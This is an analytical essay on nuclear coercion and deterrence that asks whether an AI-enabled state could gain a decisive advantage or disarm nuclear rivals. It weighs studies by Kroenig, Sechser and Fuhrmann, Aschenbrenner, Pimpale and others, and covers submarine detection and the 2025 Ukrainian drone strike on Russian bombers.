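If neither side can disarm the other, something besides strength has to settle their disputes. The political scientist Robert Jervis emphasised the balance of resolve, meaning which side cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk of nuclear war over it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough. A nuclear-armed state that is pressed on its territory or the survival of its regime may respond by raising the risk of escalation.

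A little algebra makes this more precise. Suppose that a state gains *V* if its opponent gives way, gains nothing if it backs down itself, and loses *N* in a nuclear war. Standing firm leads to war with probability *k* and otherwise succeeds, so on average it is worth (1 − *k*)*V* − *kN*. The state does better to stand firm as long as

*k* < *V* / (*V* + *N*).

If *V* is 10 and *N* is 990, the state will accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent. An opponent that would lose as much in a war but values the prize at 50 will accept nearly 5 percent. The opponent can therefore raise the risk beyond what the first state will accept, even if the first state is richer and has more tanks.

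Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that arsenal size also matters. A state with nuclear superiority expects to suffer less if the crisis ends in war, so it should be willing to run greater risks. In the example, halving *N* roughly doubles the risk that the first state will accept, to 2 percent. That is a real advantage against an opponent that cares roughly as much about the outcome, but it isn't enough here because the opponent cares five times as much.

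But as a disarming strike nears perfection, *N* approaches zero, the limit on *k* approaches 100 percent, and resolve no longer protects the opponent. Jervis and Kroenig disagree about how much a partial reduction in *N* is worth when even the smaller figure is a catastrophe.

### What the American monopoly obtained

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Those years suggest that a one-sided power to hurt is not easy to turn into gains. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes into the western sectors of Berlin.

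The United States and Britain responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal. The United States also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, but Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, which they could have done easily. Because of the airlift, the Western powers did not need the Soviet Union to open the roads, only to leave the planes alone. Preventing an attack is deterrence, and Downes and Glaser classify the American nuclear threat over Berlin as deterrent in their study. The American nuclear monopoly may have helped to keep the air routes safe, though fear of any war with the United States might have been enough.

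The United States never really attempted nuclear compellence in Eastern Europe, so the region is not a case of its failure. Among the peacetime compellent threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, the earliest American one dates from 1961. This leaves unexplained why a government with such an advantage asked for so little.

One explanation is that the United States had few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and crews would have needed days to assemble each one. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had even fewer bombs when it threatened Japan. Moral restraint also had some effect. Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. But he had ordered its use three years earlier, so his scruples evidently influenced him more in peacetime than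 in wartime.

The inability to occupy seems to explain more. The United States had demobilised most of its wartime forces, while Soviet troops were already in Poland, Hungary and eastern Germany. Bombing those countries would have killed the people Washington wanted to free. Bombing Soviet cities would have caused terrible suffering without removing Soviet troops from Warsaw, and the Red Army could have responded by marching west. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

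This also helps explain the apparent lack of American resolve. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in a war that came through Eastern Europe, and its leaders cared more about controlling that region than Americans did. They could also hurt the United States through its allies. In terms of the inequality, the Soviet Union had a large *V*, and the American *N* was well above zero even without a Soviet bomb. By contrast, Japan in 1945 had a hopeless military position and nothing comparable to threaten in return.

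### Counting threats and counting crises

One case with so many explanations cannot settle how useful nuclear weapons are for coercion, so political scientists have compared many cases statistically. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

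Sechser and Fuhrmann's later chapter, *Standoffs*, reports fuller results from 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Sechser (2011) introduced this dataset in *Militarized Compellent Threats* because the standard datasets did not separate compellence from deterrence. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this standard, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and its target did not, the rate was 16 percent, against 33 percent in all other cases. Once the researchers controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no larger than chance could explain. It is therefore defensible to conclude that nuclear weapons do not help compellent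 threats succeed, but not that they make success less likely.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 |
| Main comparison | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons | The sides with the larger and smaller arsenals |
| What counts as success | Full compliance without force | Winning the crisis, whether or not anyone made a threat |
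| Finding | No advantage from having nuclear weapons | The larger arsenal wins more often |

The two studies could both be right because, as Kroenig noted on the blog Duck of Minerva, they examine different causes and different outcomes. In his data, a state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, without compelling anyone. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, see this as a general fault in the case for nuclear superiority, which they say assumes that weapons suited to deterrence will also extract concessions.

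Kroenig's data come from the International Crisis Behavior project, whose definition of victory can be very loose. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue civilians from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The project records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had demanded anything of the other. *Standoffs* also objects that such datasets mix coercion with brute force. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States, although the threat before it had failed.

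Kroenig's result is also statistically fragile. In *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft reanalysis, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) found that an error in grouping related observations had made his estimate look too certain. By Kroenig's figures, if superiority had no effect, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong would be about 3 in 1,000. With the error corrected and a better method for small samples, the chance rose to about 7 in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. Having a second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than having the larger arsenal did. That fits Schelling's emphasis on survivable forces, but it rests on the same few crises, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions.

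Sechser and Fuhrmann offer three reasons for their finding. First, nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing the things states usually demand, so they add little to a threat to take them by force. Second, using them would bring an international backlash. Third, a challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept that backlash. In the victim's inequality, (*q* − *r*)*H* > *D*, the pain *H* is enormous, but *q*, the chance of suffering it after a refusal, is close to zero. A country defending its own existence can make *q* look much larger, which is why the same arsenal can deter an invasion but fail to free a ship's crew. American threats did not secure the release of the USS *Pueblo*'s crew in 1968, although North Korea would have lost very little by giving them up.

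A more basic objection is that success rates don't account for how much states demand. In a hypothetical example from another post on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half the demands of each. The success rates are identical, but the strong states gain 45 percent on average and the weak ones 15 percent. If nuclear states ask for more, comparing success rates could hide their leverage. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51 percent against 72 percent). This answers part of the objection, but the territorial category doesn't distinguish a demand for a border post from a demand for a province.

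How individual cases are coded can also matter. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questions whether some of the findings in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* depend on which state counts as the challenger, citing the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as an example. Sechser and Fuhrmann record a successful American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but one could equally start with the Soviet decision to send them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the conflicting results are unsurprising, because nuclear crises work in different ways and the answer depends on which ones a researcher includes.

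Neither dataset provides much evidence about the American nuclear monopoly. Kroenig's includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's includes no American threats from those years.

### The few real nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser find nuclear threats in only 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear-armed challenger and in 17 percent of Kroenig's. Both studies therefore test whether owning nuclear weapons helps, not whether threatening to use them does. Downes and Glaser find just ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. The plausible successes are Japan, the American demand over Cuba, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that brought China back to talks about their border. Three out of ten is close to the success rate of non-nuclear challengers in *Standoffs*, though ten cases are too few for the comparison to mean much.

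Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by what the target knew when it entered the dispute. A government that expects a nuclear threat and isn't prepared to face one can give way early. Those still resisting by the time of the threat tend to be the ones that care most or can retaliate, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will yield. Downes and Glaser keep this argument in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. A large nuclear advantage should help more when the threat is a surprise, because the target has not already taken it into account.

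Surprise does not guarantee success. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent Britain and France letters hinting at rocket attacks if they did not leave the Suez Canal. He was bluffing, and both countries withdrew, but very probably for other reasons. Japan was in a much worse position in 1945 than Britain and France were in 1956. Its leaders had gone to war, and decided to keep fighting, without accounting for a weapon that the United States had kept secret and that they could not answer.

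## The argument that advanced AI would make a rival's compliance unnecessary

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could hurt the Soviet Union in a way no other country could match, but it could not use the bomb to move Soviet troops out of Warsaw. Some writers on AI expect that the first state with superintelligence would escape this limit, because it could simply take what it wanted. Their argument has three premises:

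1. One state gains overwhelming military superiority from AI before others catch up.
2. It can remove its rivals' means of retaliation.
3. It can take and hold what it wants without the cooperation of their people.

Therefore it need not bargain with its rivals.

Each premise changes a different part of the attacker's calculation. A state gains by attacking if *pV* is larger than *C* plus the harm it risks from retaliation. Military superiority raises *p*, the chance of success, and lowers *C*, the losses from fighting. Disarming the rival removes the harm from retaliation. Premise 3 keeps *V* from shrinking, since a captured factory may be worth little if its engineers refuse to work. The argument concludes only that the state would not need its rival's compliance, and a state that could take a province may still lose less by demanding it.

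A weaker version of the argument drops premise 2. In that version, the state leaves its rivals' nuclear forces alone and takes only what they would not fight a nuclear war to keep.

### Who has claimed what

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others. According to Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom meant the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency, whether or not the actor was willing to use that ability. Pimpale thinks willingness should count. A germ that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared a chosen few might suit a terrorist group, but a democracy would never release it and so would gain no advantage from having it.

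Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claims. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. He therefore asserts premises 1 and 2. His remarks on robot police, which bear on premise 3, mostly concern dictators controlling their own populations.

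*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more careful and separates two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. This corresponds to the weaker version of the argument. With a "strategic monopoly", the state would also cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and their fate would depend on what it chose to do. The paper says that AI *could* bring about either, and compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

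These ideas have reached Washington. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most valuable work.

### Which predictions involve taking

Much of this writing discusses both taking and coercing without distinguishing them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AI will cancel nuclear deterrence, but they say that if it did, the winner might demand tribute from other nations "on pain of annihilation" or annex large parts of the globe. They present these possibilities together, although only tribute requires other nations to do anything. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main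 doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief in a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine". In their summary, the leader could stop all other AI programmes "through threat or actual military engagement".

The test from Schelling is what the rival would have to do for the prediction to come true.

| Prediction | Source | What must the rival do? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader annexes territory | Goldstein and Salib | Nothing | Brute force |
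| The leader collects tribute on pain of annihilation | Goldstein and Salib | Pay | Coercion by punishment |
| Tiny drones sabotage the rival's nuclear forces | Aschenbrenner | Nothing | Brute force |
| Drone swarms threaten officials and their families with instant death | Aschenbrenner | Give in, unless the drones simply kill them | Coercion, or brute force if the aim is to remove them |
| The leader offers non-interference and shared benefits in return for limits on dangerous technology | Aschenbrenner | Accept and keep to the limits | Inducement, backed by denial |
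| A treaty punishes states that break its rules on AI | Pimpale | Sign and obey | Coercion |

Only the predictions that the leader will use brute force fit the conclusion that it need not bargain. The other predictions may still come true, but they depend on the conditions that coercion always needs. Tribute is the clearest case, because the victim will pay only if it believes that paying will keep it safe, and a state that could destroy it without risk would struggle to assure it of that.

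Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China is different. He expects China to accept because it would know it was going to lose, which is how denial works. Although the deal is a bargain, it would depend on premise 1, because the Chinese government would have little reason to accept if it doubted that the United States was about to win.

Whether a state with an advantage uses it for force or for threats may also depend on whether it can reveal that advantage, as Pape argued about plans that rely on surprise. Pimpale expects capabilities that work only in secret to cause more harm than those a state can reveal, because a state gains nothing from a secret capability unless it uses it.

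### Why the leader might pull away

The case for premise 1 begins with AI that improves AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI did most of the research in an AI race, the leader's progress would no longer depend on the supply of human experts, and even a small initial lead could grow until nobody could catch up. The leader would then use the same systems to design weapons.

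There is now direct evidence that the process has started. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

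The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

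Forecasters still reacted strongly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that developers will probably build an AI in 2027 that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

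The same group's expectations have changed greatly within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent. By November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before the November update, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent. The new forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but they could change again.

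These forecasts are also about how soon such AI will arrive. Premise 1 needs one state to have it well before the others.

### How long the lead would have to be

When technology advances faster, the same lead in time produces a larger technological gap. If progress runs at *m* times its old pace, a lead of *L* years equals *m* × *L* years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade means that *m* is at least 10. A lead of two to three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace, which is the gap he sees in the Gulf War, so his comparison is consistent on its own terms. But at the same speed, a lead of three months equals only two and a half years of progress at the old pace. For three months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance at 80 times its old pace.

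The best public measurements suggest a lead of about three to four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies offer to the public but keep under their own control. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used two datasets and put the typical lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months. For comparison, Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that a Chinese model had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

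The gap between open and closed models is only a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so part of the gap comes from companies keeping their best models closed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the American lead is longer than three months. Still, any state with enough chips can run Kimi, which limits how far behind a serious competitor can fall as long as companies keep publishing models this good.

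Theft could shorten the lead further. Aschenbrenner himself thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key methods, or even a finished model, unless American companies greatly improved their security. Lifland and colleagues still think China could probably steal the training recipe for the AI researcher they expect in 2027. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a review of the debate, cites analysts who conclude that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

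Defenders of premise 1 have two good replies. The first is that measurements taken during ordinary progress may be a poor guide to explosive progress. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superior ones. Accelerating progress does widen the gap in ability, but not necessarily the gap in time, because a follower that reaches the same point three months later can start to accelerate as well. The leader would have to win during those three months or hold the follower back.

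The other reply is that models are only part of what makes a state strong in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that power will depend on both how capable the systems are and how many chips a state has to run them. If two states had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, it would be much stronger, and a state that downloads or steals a model doesn't get the chips with it. An advantage in chips could also last for years, so it supports premise 1 better than a few months' lead in models does.

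### From designs to weapons

Even a brilliant weapon design has to go through factories, testing and training. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight superbly, a country would still have to build production lines, settle thousands of small decisions on which people and departments disagree, and train its army to use the swarms. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefits of AI may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on AI.

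The time it takes to build weapons does not by itself shorten a lead. If both sides need two years to turn a design into a working arsenal and one starts three months earlier, it also finishes three months earlier and has those three months to fight and win a war. But during the two years of building, the rival can notice what is coming, copy it or prepare a defence.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the weapons. Once AI can run factories, he expects economies to grow by tens of percent a year and to produce billions of drones, as well as thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But he thinks this growth could take up to a decade to leave other economies far behind. A lead of a few months would be too short for that, unless the leader grew much faster than its rivals throughout. His claim that a few months could be decisive depends instead on the first superintelligent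 systems shutting down enemy forces by hacking, before anyone has built much hardware.

Pimpale suggests that rivals might have some warning, because early superintelligence would probably develop technologies that people already foresee, such as those otherwise expected in the next 20 to 50 years, before anything wholly unfamiliar. H. G. Wells, for example, described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel, three decades before one was built. A government that knows roughly which weapons are coming can start work on countermeasures before it has superintelligence of its own, although it may still be unable to stop them.

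### What intelligence cannot settle in war

Fearon and Alex Weisiger, political scientists who both wrote for a project at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argue that superior intelligence would not guarantee victory even with good weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often guess wrong. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was clever but risky, because if the Allies had understood it sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

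Suppose an attacker can advance by either of two roads, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker has a 0.9 chance of breaking through on the unguarded road and a 0.1 chance on the guarded one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin in secret, the attacker's chance is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 whichever road it takes. No amount of intelligence raises this figure, because, as Fearon says of coin tosses generally, the information needed to predict the result isn't available.

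But better weapons can raise the attacker's chance of success. Suppose they give it a 0.95 chance on the unguarded road and 0.85 on the guarded one. Its overall chance is now 0.9, and it hardly matters which road the defender guards. Randomness limits what an attacker can gain by outguessing its opponent, but not what it can gain by being stronger. The coalition's lopsided victory in 1991 did not come from lucky guesses, and people who accept premise 1 mostly predict greater strength.

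Weisiger separately argues that AI is unlikely to give one side overwhelming strength against a capable opponent. In Ukraine, each side has used jamming and even simple netting against the other's drones. Anything that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target, and modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army relying on AI would need constant replacements. He accepts that militaries unprepared for modern war lose badly, but he expects the advantage over a capable opponent to be smaller. Fearon adds that better sensors and targeting may help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must expose themselves by crossing open ground.

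These are good reasons to doubt easy victories between armies whose technology is a few years apart. They are weaker reasons when the gap is several decades, because netting works against today's drones and nobody knows what would work against those of 2050. Aschenbrenner insists that the leader would need only a lead like the one in the Gulf War, not godlike inventions. Fearon objects that if people can credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, the debate can never reach a conclusion, because they can answer every defence with a new imagined weapon. Goldstein and Salib take a reasonable middle position. They think the most common mistake is to underrate how much AI could change things, and the second most common is to assume AIs that can do anything.

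Cyberattack is the hardest case for the sceptics, because it needs no new factories and can spread across a whole military at once. Weisiger thinks it is the most plausible area for AI to far outperform people. He notes, however, that Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks despite strong reasons to try, and that attackers have no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks. Russia's record is weak evidence about a superhuman attacker, but the difficulty of reaching isolated systems still matters for any equipment that can work without a connection. Fearon concedes that an AI able to fix every flaw in its own side's systems while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting could greatly strengthen an ordinary attack, at least in the short run. The attacker would then need conventional forces ready to move before the defender restored its systems.

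## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

A country that has lost every battle against an AI-equipped enemy can still destroy that enemy's cities if its own nuclear forces survive. The strong version of the argument therefore depends on its second premise, that the leading state can remove its rivals' means of retaliation. A disarming strike would do this by brute force, without needing the rival to comply. If it worked, it would put the attacker in the position of Schelling's faster gunfighter.

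In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, describe three ways to disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles that survive. Both doubt that AI will make any of these reliable as long as rivals have time to respond.

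In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, however, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented this. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by about 90%, but only for the country that has the best AI.

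### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers, and the attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. On average, two launchers survive. For a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker needs a success rate *p* for which *p*²⁰⁰ = 0.95. That rate is about 0.9997, or roughly one miss in 3,900 launchers.

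Some misses are also much worse than others, because one missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale's figures of 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each give a lower maximum of 80 to 160.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because launchers of the same type share a design and a way of hiding, and the attacker would use the same sensors and software against all of them. Suppose, for example, that the plan depends on whether the sensors can tell real launchers from decoys, and there is a 95 percent chance that they can. If they can, the strike destroys every launcher. If they cannot, each launcher has only an 80 percent chance of being destroyed. The average success rate is still 99 percent and the average number of survivors is still two, but the chance of destroying every launcher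 rises from 13 percent to 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of cases, about 40 launchers survive.

When weapons share a weakness, a perfect strike is therefore more likely, but a failed one is far worse. Shared weaknesses are also why the United States spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, since a flaw that exposes every submarine is unlikely to expose the silos too.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs total success. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long taken the other view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This disagreement resembles the dispute between Jervis and Kroenig. Both views can be right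 about different decisions. A government already in a nuclear war would have good reason to save 18 cities, but a government at peace would need an extraordinary reason to start a war in which it would lose two.

### Finding submarines

Submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint clues, such as noise, small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, and traces of a wake on the surface that satellite radar can sometimes detect.

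*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer study by Pimpale, adds satellite lasers that can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones that could follow the submarine once a satellite had found it. He concedes that none of these methods would be decisive alone. Clouds block the lasers, and neither lasers nor radar can detect a submarine under sea ice. Magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, so a detector twice as far away receives an eighth of the signal.

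Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why searching for submarines always involves luck. A ship looking for a stationary object can sweep the sea in strips until it has covered everything, but a submarine can move into a strip that the ship has already searched. If a full sweep takes time *T*, the usual formula for the chance of finding a randomly moving submarine within time *t* is

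1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*),

where *e* is about 2.718. The chance reaches 95 percent when the search has lasted three times as long as a full sweep, and 99 percent at 4.6 times, but it never reaches 100 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding all of eight submarines, the search has to last about five times as long as a sweep, and the searcher must not lose the first submarine while looking for the eighth.

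Cheap drones would shorten *T*, since 100 searchers can cover the sea 100 times as fast as one. But more sensors produce more false alarms. If a network classifies a million sounds an hour and wrongly labels one in 100,000 as a submarine, it will report ten submarines an hour that don't exist. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses more real submarines. Better AI would improve this trade-off, though Stefanick argues that any algorithm can extract only so much from noisy and deliberately misleading data.

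The defender can also search for the intruders that are hunting its submarines. Russia and China keep their submarines in protected waters near home, called bastions, where their own ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can look for intruders. If these forces find intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find submarines, the defender will find an intruder before it finds a submarine three times out of four. A submarine that may be followed can also lead its pursuer past friendly sensors. American submarines need less protection of this kind because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond.

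Pimpale's view has some historical support. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, later said that his navy "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and knew where they all were. Winter-Levy agrees that the United States was better at tracking them than people commonly acknowledge, though he thinks it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Stefanick thinks such an advantage is very unlikely to return, partly because Russian and Chinese submarines are getting quieter.

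Recent research mostly supports his view. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI for processing sonar signals would improve detection, and only gradually. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming seas are shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it studied.

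Asia Times reports a bolder prediction, that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a system of this kind could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data about each target. Even with a 5 percent survival rate, a fleet with ten submarines at sea would have a 40 percent chance that at least one survived, if their fates were independent.

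Stefanick and Pimpale disagree mainly about who will have the new technology. Stefanick expects both sides' sensors to improve in parallel, which favours the side operating near its own coast. Pimpale accepts that this may be right for ordinary progress, but he describes a world in which AI has put one side many years ahead.

### Finding launchers on land

A missile silo can't move, and an accurate nuclear warhead can destroy it, so silos are protected only by the chance that their owner would fire the missiles before the attack arrives. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. These trucks stay in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, but in a crisis they disperse along roads and hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting.

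AI is well suited to looking for trucks that carry nuclear missiles, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. The difficulty is that a truck may have moved far since a satellite last imaged it. Pimpale says it now takes roughly half an hour for another radar satellite to pass over. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. If the gap were three minutes, the area would be about 13 square kilometres. The defender can also make the search harder by driving faster, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Winter-Levy mentions this as one of several defences that need no advanced technology.

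The defender could also use decoys. If each of 100 launchers has four convincing imitations, the attacker has 500 targets. Another option is to cover roads with metal mesh, which blocks satellite radar, and add cloth to block cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could do this within weeks or months. The attacker might then look for exhaust fumes, and the defender might respond by sealing and ventilating the covered roads.

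By that stage, the defender would have built something like the shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned. Pimpale counts this partly as a success for the attacker, because the defender would have had to turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. But he accepts that many launchers would probably survive, which matters more for deterrence than how much they cost.

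An attack without warning would avoid much of this problem, because the trucks would still be in their garrisons and only the few submarines at sea would be in unknown positions. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. By Pimpale's account, they identified 799 points to hit, estimated that hitting them would take 2,890 warheads, and concluded that the attack could succeed. Russia's forces were then in poor condition, and Pimpale thinks some of the assumptions were optimistic. In 2017 Lieber and Press added that more accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads. Pimpale infers that a strike with these smaller warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it.

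A disarming strike is vulnerable because it relies on surprise. The attacker's armed forces would have to prepare for months without a leak, and at any sign of the plan the rival would move its missile trucks onto the roads and send more submarines to sea.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine has already carried out a surprise attack on part of a nuclear force. On 1 June 2025, it launched small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and hit bombers parked in the open. Some were types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

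The attack supports part of the case for disarming strikes. Cheap weapons reached their targets from inside Russia, where early-warning systems were no help, and Russia's nuclear arsenal had not deterred Ukraine from trying. But parked bombers are the easiest part of an arsenal to hit, and Russia's submarines and silos were untouched. Even by Ukraine's count, many bombers survived. That didn't matter to Ukraine, which wanted to reduce the bombing of its cities, but an attempt to disarm Russia would have failed. Winter-Levy draws almost the opposite lesson from the attack, that a state facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle in nuclear devices the same way.

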